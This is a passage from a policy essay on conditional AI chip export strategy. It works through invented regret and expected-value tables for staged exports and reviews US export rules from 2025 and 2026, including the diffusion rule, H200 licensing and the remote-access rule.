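There may also be no client for this kind of analysis. The seven Colorado River states needed an analysis they could all accept, whereas American chip policy has come from a small number of officials, often one deal at a time, and changes quickly. The diffusion rule lasted about four months, less time than a modest study would take. The lack of a client may matter more than the lack of a model. A simple model was enough for the Pentagon's weapons study, which had a client that needed to buy a stockpile.

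## What would a full analysis of an AI export strategy look like?

We can do a small version of the missing analysis by hand. Suppose a government is choosing among three ways to sell AI chips abroad. It could export widely, which suits an adoption-first strategy, or sell only to a few close allies, which suits a frontier-first strategy. It could also stage its exports, delivering chips in batches and tightening the terms when a signpost reaches its trigger.

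The futures come from two of Sullivan and Feldman's three questions: whether takeoff is fast or slow, and whether rivals find American advances hard or easy to copy. The scores are invented. They run from 0 to 100 and combine security and commercial results, which a real study should score separately.

| Strategy | Fast, hard to copy | Fast, easy to copy | Slow, hard to copy | Slow, easy to copy |
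|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export widely | 20 | 45 | 70 | 90 |
| Restrict | 90 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Staged exports | 70 | 55 | 68 | 75 |

As before, a protected lead is worth most in a fast takeoff, and customers matter most in a slow one. In the second column, rivals soon have whatever the leader builds, and no strategy does well.

Subtracting each score from the best in its column gives the regrets.

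| Strategy | Fast, hard to copy | Fast, easy to copy | Slow, hard to copy | Slow, easy to copy | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export widely | 70 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Restrict | 0 | 5 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Staged exports | 20 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 20 |

Staged exports win easily under Savage's rule, although they are the best strategy in only one of the four futures.

### Can people with different forecasts agree on it?

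Suppose copying is equally likely to be hard or easy, whatever the speed of takeoff. If *p* is the probability of a fast takeoff, the expected scores are

export widely: 80 − 47.5*p*

restrict: 45 + 25*p*

staged exports: 71.5 − 9*p*

Staged exports have the highest expected score when *p* is between about 22% and 78%. An official who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 30% and one who puts it at 70% would therefore both choose staged exports if they maximise expected score. The mixed strategy in the earlier toy case never had the highest expected score because it made the same compromise in every future, whereas staged exports are adjusted as the evidence changes.

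The trade ministry's 10% and the defence ministry's 80% both fall slightly outside the range. The trade ministry would prefer to export widely and would expect to lose 4.65 points by staging, while the defence ministry would prefer to restrict and would expect to lose only 0.7. Each ministry would expect to lose more than 20 points, by its own estimate, if it accepted the other's first choice, so staging is an obvious compromise.

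The range also depends on how likely people think it is that copying is hard. If they put the chance at 80%, staged exports come first when *p* is between about 10% and 51%. If they put it at 20%, staged exports come first when *p* is above about 41%. Two officials who both put the chance of a fast takeoff at 60% could therefore disagree about policy. The one who thinks there is an 80% chance that copying is hard would choose restriction, and the one who thinks there is a 20% chance would choose staging.

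### What if the trigger fails?

These scores assume that the government tightens in time. Suppose it doesn't, and staged exports therefore score only 25 and 45 in the two fast futures. Their worst regret then rises to 65, above restriction's 60, so Savage's rule selects restriction.

That reversal is limited evidence against staged exports, because the rule ignores how likely the trigger is to fail. A trigger that fails once in a thousand times counts the same as one that always fails. The reversal also depends on a small margin. If the government tightened very late, but early enough to raise the score from 25 to 31, staged exports would rank first again.

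Average scores are a better guide here. If all four futures are equally likely, restriction averages 57.5 and exporting widely averages 56.25. Staged exports average 67 if the trigger works and 53.25 if it fails. The trigger therefore has to work more than about 31% of the time for staging to beat restriction.

This standard is harder to meet than it looks, because assuming equal odds for each speed of takeoff favors the staged strategy. Under that assumption, the two simpler strategies perform almost equally, and neither performs well. If officials have good reason to expect one speed of takeoff, one of the simpler strategies becomes much stronger.

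| Chance of a fast takeoff | Best alternative to staging | How often the trigger must work |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Export widely | 63% |
| 50% | Restrict | 31% |
| 70% | Restrict | 86% |

A government can make a rough estimate of whether its trigger is good enough. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, studied whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models, and worked out the chance that defenders put a new model to use before attackers obtain an equivalent. The same reasoning applies to a race between an export control and a rival. Suppose the control takes *L* months on average to take effect after the signal, and the rival takes *R* months on average to get what the control is meant to deny it. If each has a constant chance of finishing in any given month,

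chance that the control comes first = *R* / (*R* + *L*)

If the rival needs six months on average, a control that takes a year comes first only a third of the time. That is barely enough if the two speeds of takeoff are equally likely. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 70%, the average delay can be at most about a month. The formula covers only delay, not the chance that officials miss the signal or decide not to act on it.

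### How much is it worth to know the future?

If the government knew before the first shipment which future was coming, it would restrict exports in the first, stage them in the second and export widely in the other two. If the four futures were equally likely, it could expect an average of 76.25 points, compared with 67 for staging with a trigger that works. The difference of 9.25 points is the value of perfect information. If officials valued a point at $1 billion, they should pay no more than $9.25 billion to learn which future was coming.

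Real monitoring is worth less than this because it produces errors and much of the evidence will arrive after some chips have left the country. It is worthless if every possible result would lead to the same decision. But the figure is an upper limit only for a government that already has a reliable trigger. Without one, monitoring can add more, because raising the trigger's success rate from 50% to 80% would add about 4.1 points to the average score of staged exports.

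The same arithmetic can show what to monitor. Knowing only the speed of takeoff would add 8 points to the best average, and knowing only how hard copying is would add 4.25. That favours spending on measuring takeoff speed, but the difficulty of copying may still be worth measuring first because it is easier to observe. Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, recommend gathering whatever new information has the highest marginal net benefit, which depends on its cost as well as its value.

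The two ministries would also disagree about the monitoring budget. Perfect information is worth about 4 points to the trade ministry, which is fairly sure that takeoff will be slow, and about 9 to the defence ministry.

A full analysis would need a more elaborate calculation, because an export programme produces information over time. For example, the first batch of chips shows how well the buyer guards them. Analysts have used the concept of value of information for decades, but *Adaptive resource management and the value of information* (2011) found few examples of its use in ecology and almost none that considered the future effects of management decisions. An export study that treated information as arriving all at once would probably undervalue small trial shipments.

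### A pathway for staged exports

The government could begin by delivering a fifth of the chips. The contract would make each later batch depend on an inspection and on published conditions. Officials would draft the order to tighten export controls before they needed it, and the buyer could rent more computing power in the meantime.

Three signposts would be enough to start with:

- AI's share of AI research at the leading companies, as a sign of takeoff speed
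- the number of months rivals take to match a new American model
- the share of exported chips whose location and user officials can confirm

The first two track outside conditions, and the third tracks how well the policy is working. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) recommends using both kinds. Outside conditions usually change first, but decision makers may find evidence about the policy's performance more convincing.

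Raso and colleagues advise using the fewest signposts that can distinguish situations calling for different actions. Three more capability tests might only seem to confirm the first signpost, because their scores would tend to rise together. By contrast, analysts have to read the takeoff and copying signposts jointly.

| What officials see | What they do |
|---|---|
| Weak signs of a fast takeoff | Inspect sites, finish the draft order and warn buyers, but keep delivering |
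| Strong signs of a fast takeoff, and copying is slow | Stop all further batches except to the closest allies, and limit rentals |
| Strong signs of a fast takeoff, but copying is quick | Delay the next batch, and put most of the effort into protecting model weights |
| Takeoff looks slow, and copying is quick | Bring later batches forward and admit more buyers |
| Takeoff looks slow, and copying is slow | Keep to the schedule |
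| A buyer's chips are missing | Stop that buyer's deliveries, whatever the other signposts show |

The two slow cases differ because, in the invented scores, exporting widely beats staging by 15 points when copying is easy but by only 2 when it is hard. Loosening quickly is therefore worth the risk only when copying is easy.

"Weak" and "strong" signals need definitions, and Haasnoot and colleagues suggest statistical ones. A signal could count as strong if a trend that large would appear less than 5% of the time when nothing had changed, and as weak if such a trend would appear up to 25% of the time.

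They also describe a way to test a signpost before relying on it. Analysts working on the Dutch Delta Programme generated many artificial weather records, some with climate change and some without, and checked when each signpost would have given a signal. In half of the records with strong warming, a measure of summer drought gave a signal between about 2025 and 2035. Export analysts could do the same with simulated histories of AI progress and count how often the trigger would have gone off in time. That would give them an estimate of the trigger's reliability, though the estimate would depend on the simulation.

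The legal process for tightening export controls can be quick. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the US government filed its rule on remote access to chips on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on November 19. The rule requires licences for data centres that use advanced American chips and provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers.

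The political part took much longer. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that a congressman had introduced a bill to close the same loophole the year before. By the time the rule appeared, Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, was already suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. A government should measure its lead time from the first credible warning, not from the day officials file the rule.

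### Reversing a false alarm

If nobody reverses a false alarm, staged exports become restriction, and their average score in the slow futures would fall from 71.5 to 45, a loss of 26.5. A missed alarm lowers their average score in the fast futures by 27.5. Because the two losses are so close, planning how to reverse controls deserves nearly as much attention as planning how to tighten them.

The simplest safeguard is an expiry date, so that the order to stop deliveries would lapse after ninety days unless a second reading confirmed the first. Meanwhile, the government would reserve the undelivered chips for the buyer and let it rent computing power under supervision, which would give the buyer less reason to turn to Huawei. If the alarm proved false, the delayed batch would go out first. But the order might lapse during a real takeoff if the second reading was late. Officials could reduce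 that risk by continuing inspections after the ban on deliveries expired.

The United States has already reversed an AI export control within weeks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, anywhere. On June 26, 2026, the government exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable returned on July 1 with tighter safeguards.

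Restoring access in steps is a useful precedent, whether or not the original order was a mistake. But a company can switch a model back on in a day, while lost chip customers would be much harder to win back.

### What a real study would add

Three strategies and four futures can illustrate the reasoning, but they leave out most of what makes the decision hard. A study of greenhouse gas emissions gives an idea of the scale a full analysis needs. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 versions of a climate and economic model from published research. They found the best emissions policy for each version, then tested every policy in all 100 versions. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret ended net emissions by 2050. Maximising the average result, with every version treated as equally likely,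 delayed that date by nearly thirty years.

An export study could choose its candidate strategies in the same way. For instance, it could find the best strategy under Krishnan's view of chip sales to China and test it under Amodei's, and vice versa. This would also make it harder for an official to get a preferred answer by choosing which strategies to consider.

Rennels and colleagues found that emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. In the worked example, the worst mistakes from exporting too widely and from restricting too much are nearly equal, at 70 and 60, but those scores are invented. Finding out whether one kind of mistake is actually much worse than the other may be the most useful thing a full study could do.

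#### Ranges for each uncertainty

A study would vary at least the length of takeoff, the time rivals need to copy a result, the share of chips that buyers divert, the speed of Chinese chip production and the reliability of the trigger. Some of these would need very wide ranges. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) lets users set the computation needed to automate every task anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ operations, a factor of 100 million. Users can also choose whether automation arrives abruptly or gradually.

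*GATE* has an optional feature that would suit a study of triggers. In it, a simulated planner considers several possible paths for AI and learns only gradually which one is real, because the paths look identical until some of them level off. But Epoch AI assumes that the real path always ends in full automation. Analysts would have to change that assumption to include a future in which AI stalls, which is when long-lasting export restrictions would be hardest to justify.

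Commey's study shows how much the results depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. It compares four policies for a powerful model: keeping it under the developer's control, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with almost none. Commey varied thirteen inputs over 2,048 combinations. Keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 7.7% of them when the ranges were narrow, 18.3% when they were moderate and 32.3% when they were wide. An export study should therefore repeat its analysis with narrower and wider ranges, and report any recommendation that changes.

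Commey also found that the benefits of wider access and the chance of a serious failure in the controlled system affected the ranking at least as much as how quickly adversaries found substitutes. Export analysts who looked only at how fast China could catch up might leave out similar factors.

#### Measures that stay separate

A single score hides a judgement about how much each outcome matters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that exporting widely would leave the United States with a lead of 3 months and 60% of the foreign market, staging exports with 7 months and 45%, and restricting them with 9 months and 20%. None of the three strategies is better than another on both measures. A fourth strategy that gave 6 months and 40% could be dropped, because staging is better on both.

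The choice among the remaining three depends on how many percentage points of market share a month of lead is worth. Exporting widely is best below 3.75 points, staging is best between 3.75 and 12.5, and restriction is best above 12.5. Ministers can debate that value openly, but if lead and market share are merged into one score, an analyst has already chosen it for them.

According to *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, one of the main uses of modelling is to find a set of actions worth a closer look and make the trade-offs among them more transparent. Lempert (2019) writes in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that versions of the method with several objectives still need development. For exports, the objectives measured separately would probably include stability between the great powers and relations with allies, neither of which has an obvious unit of measurement.

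#### Rivals and partners who respond

Commey's actors don't react to one another and *GATE* has no rival governments, so neither could serve as the core of an export study without major changes. The study would need at least a Chinese government, American and Chinese chipmakers, and several kinds of buyer, each with its own rules for responding. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists some responses that researchers still need to examine, including a home-grown Chinese chip industry, allies loosening their ties, and better algorithms developed because chips are scarce.

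Partners would also remember earlier decisions, so each use of the trigger in the model should raise the chance that buyers look for other suppliers, even if access is soon restored.

#### Data that nobody has yet

Much of the necessary evidence doesn't exist or is in government files. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls depend on abilities they don't themselves provide: verifying who uses a chip after its sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and stopping restricted users from getting equivalent computing power through the cloud or by combining weaker chips. If officials lack those abilities, an analyst can't tell whether a control failed because of poor design or evasion.

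Evidence on copying is better, but easy to misread. Commey cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. These figures measure the time between releases, and a particular user may need much longer to put a model to work. The Chinese company Moonshot, for instance, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running its Kimi K3 model.

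Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured but that are needed to decide whether to publish a model. The direct counterparts of the first two in exports are how long a determined rival would need to find a substitute by any route and how long ordinary users would need. If China could replace refused chips in six months while an Indian hospital needed three years, the refusal would mostly delay the hospital.

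Governments could begin collecting some of these data now. Tang reports that the November 2026 rule requires overseas data centres serving companies in countries including China and Russia to identify their end users. If the Commerce Department kept those records in a consistent form, analysts could start to estimate how many exported chips serve restricted customers and how quickly those customers replace a supplier that cuts them off.

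## Can a government carry out a conditional export policy?

In the worked example, staged exports rank first only if the government tightens its controls when a signpost reaches its trigger and loosens them again after a false alarm. The best evidence on whether a real government would do this comes from the United States, which changed its AI export policy at least five times in 2025 and 2026.

The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires export rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely" but also to have "the flexibility to be adapted". These requirements are hard to combine. Both phrases appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the diffusion rule.

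### What Washington did in 2025 and 2026

The bureau, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, published the diffusion rule five days before President Biden left office in January 2025. Companies in 18 close partner countries could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, while countries under arms embargoes, such as China, remained shut out. Buyers elsewhere could get small quantities without a licence and larger ones up to a national limit, which the bureau fixed for 2025 to 2027 to make supply predictable. Buyers in this group that accepted strict security measures could get many more. The bureau had studied the question with other agencies for a year, but in explaining the rule it did not mention any trigger announced beforehand.

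Companies had until May 15 to comply. On May 13 the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, would not enforce it in the meantime, and would issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The reversal followed a change of president and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, protests from industry and allied governments. The bureau had no replacement ready. It sent a rule on the subject to the White House for review in February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), but didn't formally rescind the old one until November. For eighteen months companies couldn't be sure which parts of the old rule still applied, because some parts restated earlier guidance.

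The next large change came in December 2025, when the government decided to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China and take 25% of the proceeds. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such licences, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. An exporter has to certify that American customers won't wait longer for chips and that the Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory has to test each shipment. Sales of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, so the limit would stop rising once American customers moved on to newer chips.

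None of these conditions depends on how fast AI is advancing or how close Chinese models are to the frontier. Officials could refuse licences in a fast takeoff, but nothing in the rule would require them to. The decision to open the market also looks improvised, because the bureau justified it by the need to preserve American leadership in AI and didn't point to any condition set in advance that Nvidia or China had met.

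The June 2026 order on foreign access to Mythos and Fable, which led Anthropic to withdraw both models for a few weeks, doesn't appear to have followed a published threshold either. A company couldn't have predicted the order from the diffusion rule, which covered model weights but put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or online service.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 is harder to classify. A congressman had proposed closing the same loophole a year earlier, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. But the timing suggests the department was reacting to events. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, in a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, the company suspected of diverting chips. Dille (2026), in *Commerce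 Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal.

The drafting was unusual too. In a statement dated November 15, the Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another agency write one of the bureau's rules. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the government also skipped the usual public comment period. So officials had long intended to close the loophole, but they hadn't said what would make them act.

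On November 16, the day the bureau filed that rule, the Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies that it would help to sell American AI abroad. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, says each group had to offer a complete package, from hardware to applications. In return, the groups get faster export reviews and priority when the government refers projects for federal finance. The programme is the clearest case of a government following steps it had set out beforehand, because the 2025 executive order had already created it. But its conditions concern what the sellers offer, not the pace of AI or the behaviour of rivals.

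### Conditions written into the rules

The diffusion rule did contain one condition that would have adjusted itself. It controlled the weights of closed models, which developers keep to themselves, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. The bureau chose that measure as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Open-weight models were exempt. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one, so the threshold could rise:

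threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model

If a company published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with fewer would become exempt from the control without any official having to decide. This makes sense because guarding a model's weights achieves little if anyone can download an equally good model. The automatic exemption also ties the policy to one of the main uncertainties, how easily rivals can match American advances.

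The choice of measure would have caused problems, though. The control would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold wouldn't have moved if open-weight models had improved through better methods instead of more computation. A Chinese laboratory could also have loosened the American control by publishing a very large model, even a mediocre one. The threshold could only rise, so officials who wanted to tighten the control in a fast takeoff would have needed a new rule. The government never enforced the control, and removed it in November 2026. Any future restriction on a model will therefore need either a new rule or another order like the one Anthropic received.

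Dates are simpler conditions, but they do little to bind the officials who set them, because those officials can also move them. Another of the bureau's rules lets factories ship chips more easily if the chips come from "authorized" designers. The terms of that status were due to change in spring 2026. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change, perhaps sensibly, by about eight months, to December 31.

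A deadline is more likely to hold if the control takes effect automatically. In November 2025 the bureau suspended a rule that applied restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, unless the bureau extended it (Bureau of Industry and Security (2025)). To keep the rule suspended, officials would have to make and defend a new decision, which is harder than ignoring a trigger.

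### Giving safer chips lighter treatment

Conditions can also apply to the product. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga, a fellow at the American think tank Institute for Progress, proposes that the government state which security properties would qualify a chip for lighter restrictions. These would include properties that no chip yet has, and companies would work out how to provide them.

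The proposal starts from a gap in the diffusion rule, which let a firm in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 chips a year without a licence, counted as equivalents of Nvidia's H100. That many chips cost about $42.5 million, while a smuggler could set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars. Burga would cut the limit to 200 for countries that the government trusts less, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate. To earn the certificate, a chip would need at least one of these features:

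- officials and the exporter can check regularly, for example every month, that it hasn't moved to a forbidden country;
- it becomes much less useful for forbidden purposes, for instance because its operating licence lapses.

In either case, tampering would have to be costly, and the chip would have to resist it or show signs of it. Exporters would have to report any successful tampering, and the government could revoke the certificate.

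To check a chip's location, a secure server sends it a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 kilometres from the server. A smuggler could take the chip offline, but officials would then know which chip to investigate. Burga says advanced chips can already support this check, whereas some of the other features could take years to develop.

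A smuggler who wants 10,000 uncertified chips needs six shell companies under a limit of 1,700 and fifty under a limit of 200. The extra companies cost very little compared with chips worth $250 million. The lower limit therefore helps mainly because fifty new importers are easier to notice than six, which requires someone to be looking for them. Burga describes the bureau as chronically short of money and staff. To reduce its workload, Burga would require chipmakers to prove that their security works and would let one certificate cover all identical chips.

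In 2016 the bureau set an encouraging precedent by exempting sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. All the major American cloud providers now offer services that comply. However, that standard used existing technology, and the government would find it harder to specify security features that nobody has built.

Conditions on products give companies a better incentive to report evidence than triggers based on AI capability do, because a chipmaker gains sales by proving that its chips are secure, while an AI company may lose sales by reporting a dangerous new ability. The trade and defence ministries could also support such a rule without agreeing on how likely a fast takeoff is. But a secure chip is just as powerful as an insecure one, and officials couldn't use the rule to decide when to stop sales of either. Burga would not use the scheme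 to sell chips to China or Russia, whose governments might defeat the security features. The government would also need to rewrite the proposal, because it amends a part of the diffusion rule that officials never enforced. Officials could attach similar conditions to the licences now required for countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

### Buyers who fear being cut off

The power to tighten controls later protects the exporting country, but it also makes foreign buyers doubt that their supply will last. Suppose American chips are worth 100 to a Gulf buyer if supply continues and 20 if Washington cuts it off partway, while Huawei's chips are worth 70 either way. If *c* is the chance of a cut-off, the American chips have an expected value of 100 − 80*c*, so the buyer will choose them only if *c* is below 37.5%.

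A government that would cut supply only in a fast takeoff, which has a 30% chance of happening, keeps this customer. But if the buyer thinks Washington might also cut supply after a scandal or a change of president, and puts the total chance of a cutoff at 40%, the American chips are worth only 68 to the buyer. The government then has to offer a discount of at least 2 or lose the sale.

The loss could change which strategy is best. In the worked example, with all four futures equally likely and a trigger that works, staged exports averaged 71.5 in the two slow futures. They would remain the best of the three strategies unless doubts about supply cut that average by more than 19 points.

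The remote-access rule gives buyers several reasons for doubt. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the commerce secretary can add any country to the five that now need licences, after consulting one other senior official. Countries that tolerate evasion might face import restrictions or a lower status in the export system. Morrison Foerster says the bureau also made contestable claims about whether some earlier data-centre arrangements were legal. Buyers who thought they were following the rules might therefore worry about past deals as well as future supply. Burga warns that broad restrictions can lead foreign companies to redesign their products without American components.

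A government can reassure buyers by giving up some of its freedom to act.

| Remedy | What the buyer gains | What the government gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Published triggers | A way to estimate the chance of a cut-off | Freedom to act for other reasons |
| Notice periods | Time to adjust or find another supplier | Speed |
| Guaranteed service for existing customers | Continued use of what it has bought | Power over chips already abroad |

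Published triggers would help the Gulf buyer by lowering its estimate of *c* from 40% to 30%, but companies can also use a published limit to work out how to stay below it. The remote-access rule applies to data centres that provide Chinese and other restricted customers with more than 12 million units of processing performance, roughly that of 750 H100 chips. The bureau counts linked data centres together to stop companies from dividing the work among sites. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest.

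If a rival is close, a notice period can make an export control much less likely to come in time. By the earlier formula, a control that takes one month on average comes before a rival that needs six months about 86% of the time. If notice raises the average delay to four months, the figure falls to 60%. In the worked example, 60% is more than enough for staged exports to rank first if fast and slow takeoff are equally likely, but too low if the chance of a fast takeoff is 30% or 70%.

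The remote-access rule partly avoids this problem by treating new and existing business differently. New shipments to the affected data centres needed licences as soon as the rule took effect, but data centres already serving restricted customers had 90 days to get a licence. Export planners could copy this arrangement, which stops the buyer from stockpiling during the notice period but gives the buyer time to protect its current users.

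Guaranteed service would do the most for the Gulf buyer. If a cut-off stopped new deliveries but left existing chips working with full support, the American chips might still be worth 50 to the buyer. The buyer would then choose them as long as *c* was below 60%. But the government would give up one of the main advantages of renting out computing power, the ability to stop the service. It could limit the guarantee to ordinary uses, such as running a hospital's software, and exclude the training of large models, but then inspectors would have to tell the two apart.

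Another option is for the government to keep the right to stop supply for any reason but promise to compensate the buyer only if it does so outside its published conditions. In the example, the buyer puts the chance of such a cut-off at 10%, so a promise to pay 20 is worth 2 to it, as much as the discount. Buyers might reasonably ask who would enforce the promise against a later administration.

### Why officials may ignore their own trigger

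Even a good trigger gives false alarms, and companies that lose sales have an incentive to point this out. The signpost in the earlier example detects 80% of fast takeoffs and gives a false alarm in 20% of slow ones. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 30%, about 37% of the alarms will be false. A lobbyist can truthfully tell ministers that acting on an alarm has more than a one-in-three chance of hurting an industry for nothing. The case for acting is still strong, because the expected loss is 1.1 from a needless pause and 12.6 from ignoring the alarm. But a pause immediately hurts a few companies that can name the orders they lost, while its benefit is harder to show because it is a disaster that didn't happen.

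Investment adds to the pressure. Once a project as large as the U.S. Department of Commerce's chip deal with Qatar is under way, stopping it would hurt chipmakers, builders, lenders and a friendly government. It would also embarrass the officials who negotiated the deal, and Adner and Levinthal's work on companies suggests that they would find reasons to continue. The 25% fee on H200 sales gives the government its own financial interest in exports to China. A fixed fee for an inspection or a licence would create less of a conflict, because the revenue wouldn't grow with the value of the chips sold.

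Officials can use disputed measurements, such as METR's and Tadepalli's rival estimates of AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic, as an excuse to wait. The government could reduce this problem by naming the assessor and the method beforehand and agreeing to act on the assessor's figure even if other experts disputed it. It would then sometimes have to act on a figure its own experts thought was wrong.

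A change of administration can remove the trigger. The diffusion rule's national limits were supposed to last through 2027, but the new administration abandoned them two days before companies had to comply. The four-month delay before compliance was meant to help companies prepare and comment, but it also gave opponents time to organise and left the decision to a president who hadn't approved the rule. A government that wants a conditional policy to last needs either the other party's support before announcing it or a law, which is harder to repeal than a rule. But a law would also be harder to correct if the trigger turned out to be poor, as the 10²⁶ threshold probably would have been.

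Some failures may result from understaffing. By July 2026 the export programme had received 78 applications, three times as many as officials expected, and officials were warning that the Commerce and State departments had too few people for the work, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The bureau expected its H200 rule to add about 100 licence applications a year. Staged exports would also require inspections, signpost readings and batch-by-batch decisions. If the staff who promote exports grew faster than the staff who check them, officials might miss a trigger because nobody had read the signpost.

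Batch-by-batch licences offer some protection against all of this. If each batch needs a new approval based on a recent inspection, deliveries stop when officials do nothing. Lobbyists would then have to persuade an official to sign, which leaves a record of who ignored the evidence. The protection is weaker against a president who wants the sale, and a shortage of inspectors would delay safe shipments along with dangerous ones.

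### Adaptation or the lack of a strategy?

Washington has arguably been adapting. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend of expanding controls on China since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". Officials first restricted chips, then extended the controls to more countries as evidence of smuggling grew, and then covered rented computing power as Chinese companies turned to data centres abroad. The order against Anthropic lasted only a few weeks. Leaving every rule unchanged since 2022 would have made policy easier to predict but left obvious loopholes open.

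Surprise has its uses as well. The remote-access rule took effect so quickly that Chinese companies had little time to stockpile.

The case against is that officials rarely said what would make them change course. The H200 decision relaxed controls on China itself during a supposed trend towards tighter ones. The replacement for the diffusion rule took eighteen months. Officials also did not explain how they would choose between promoting and controlling exports when the two conflicted, although they advanced both on the same day in November 2026. The two policies can be consistent, since a government may want to sell widely to trusted buyers while keeping chips from China. But a buyer in Malaysia could be offered an export package and now needs a licence for the chips, so it would have trouble telling which policy took priority.

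A fair test is whether a well-informed outsider could have used the government's published policy and later events to predict a change. The export packages pass, and the remote-access rule passes in part, because Morrison Foerster found that the industry had generally expected some provisions but not others. The H200 licences and the order against Anthropic seem to fail. They might still have been good decisions, since officials can have secret intelligence or good judgement, but buyers and rivals couldn't have planned for them.

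On this evidence, the United States can tighten or loosen an export control within days or weeks once its leaders want to. It has shown much less ability to say beforehand when it will do so, or to keep a condition in force long enough to learn whether it works. This is a serious problem for staged exports, which depend on buyers believing that supply will continue until a stated condition is met. Officials could make their next reversal easier to defend by publishing, with each new control, the evidence that would lead them to remove it.
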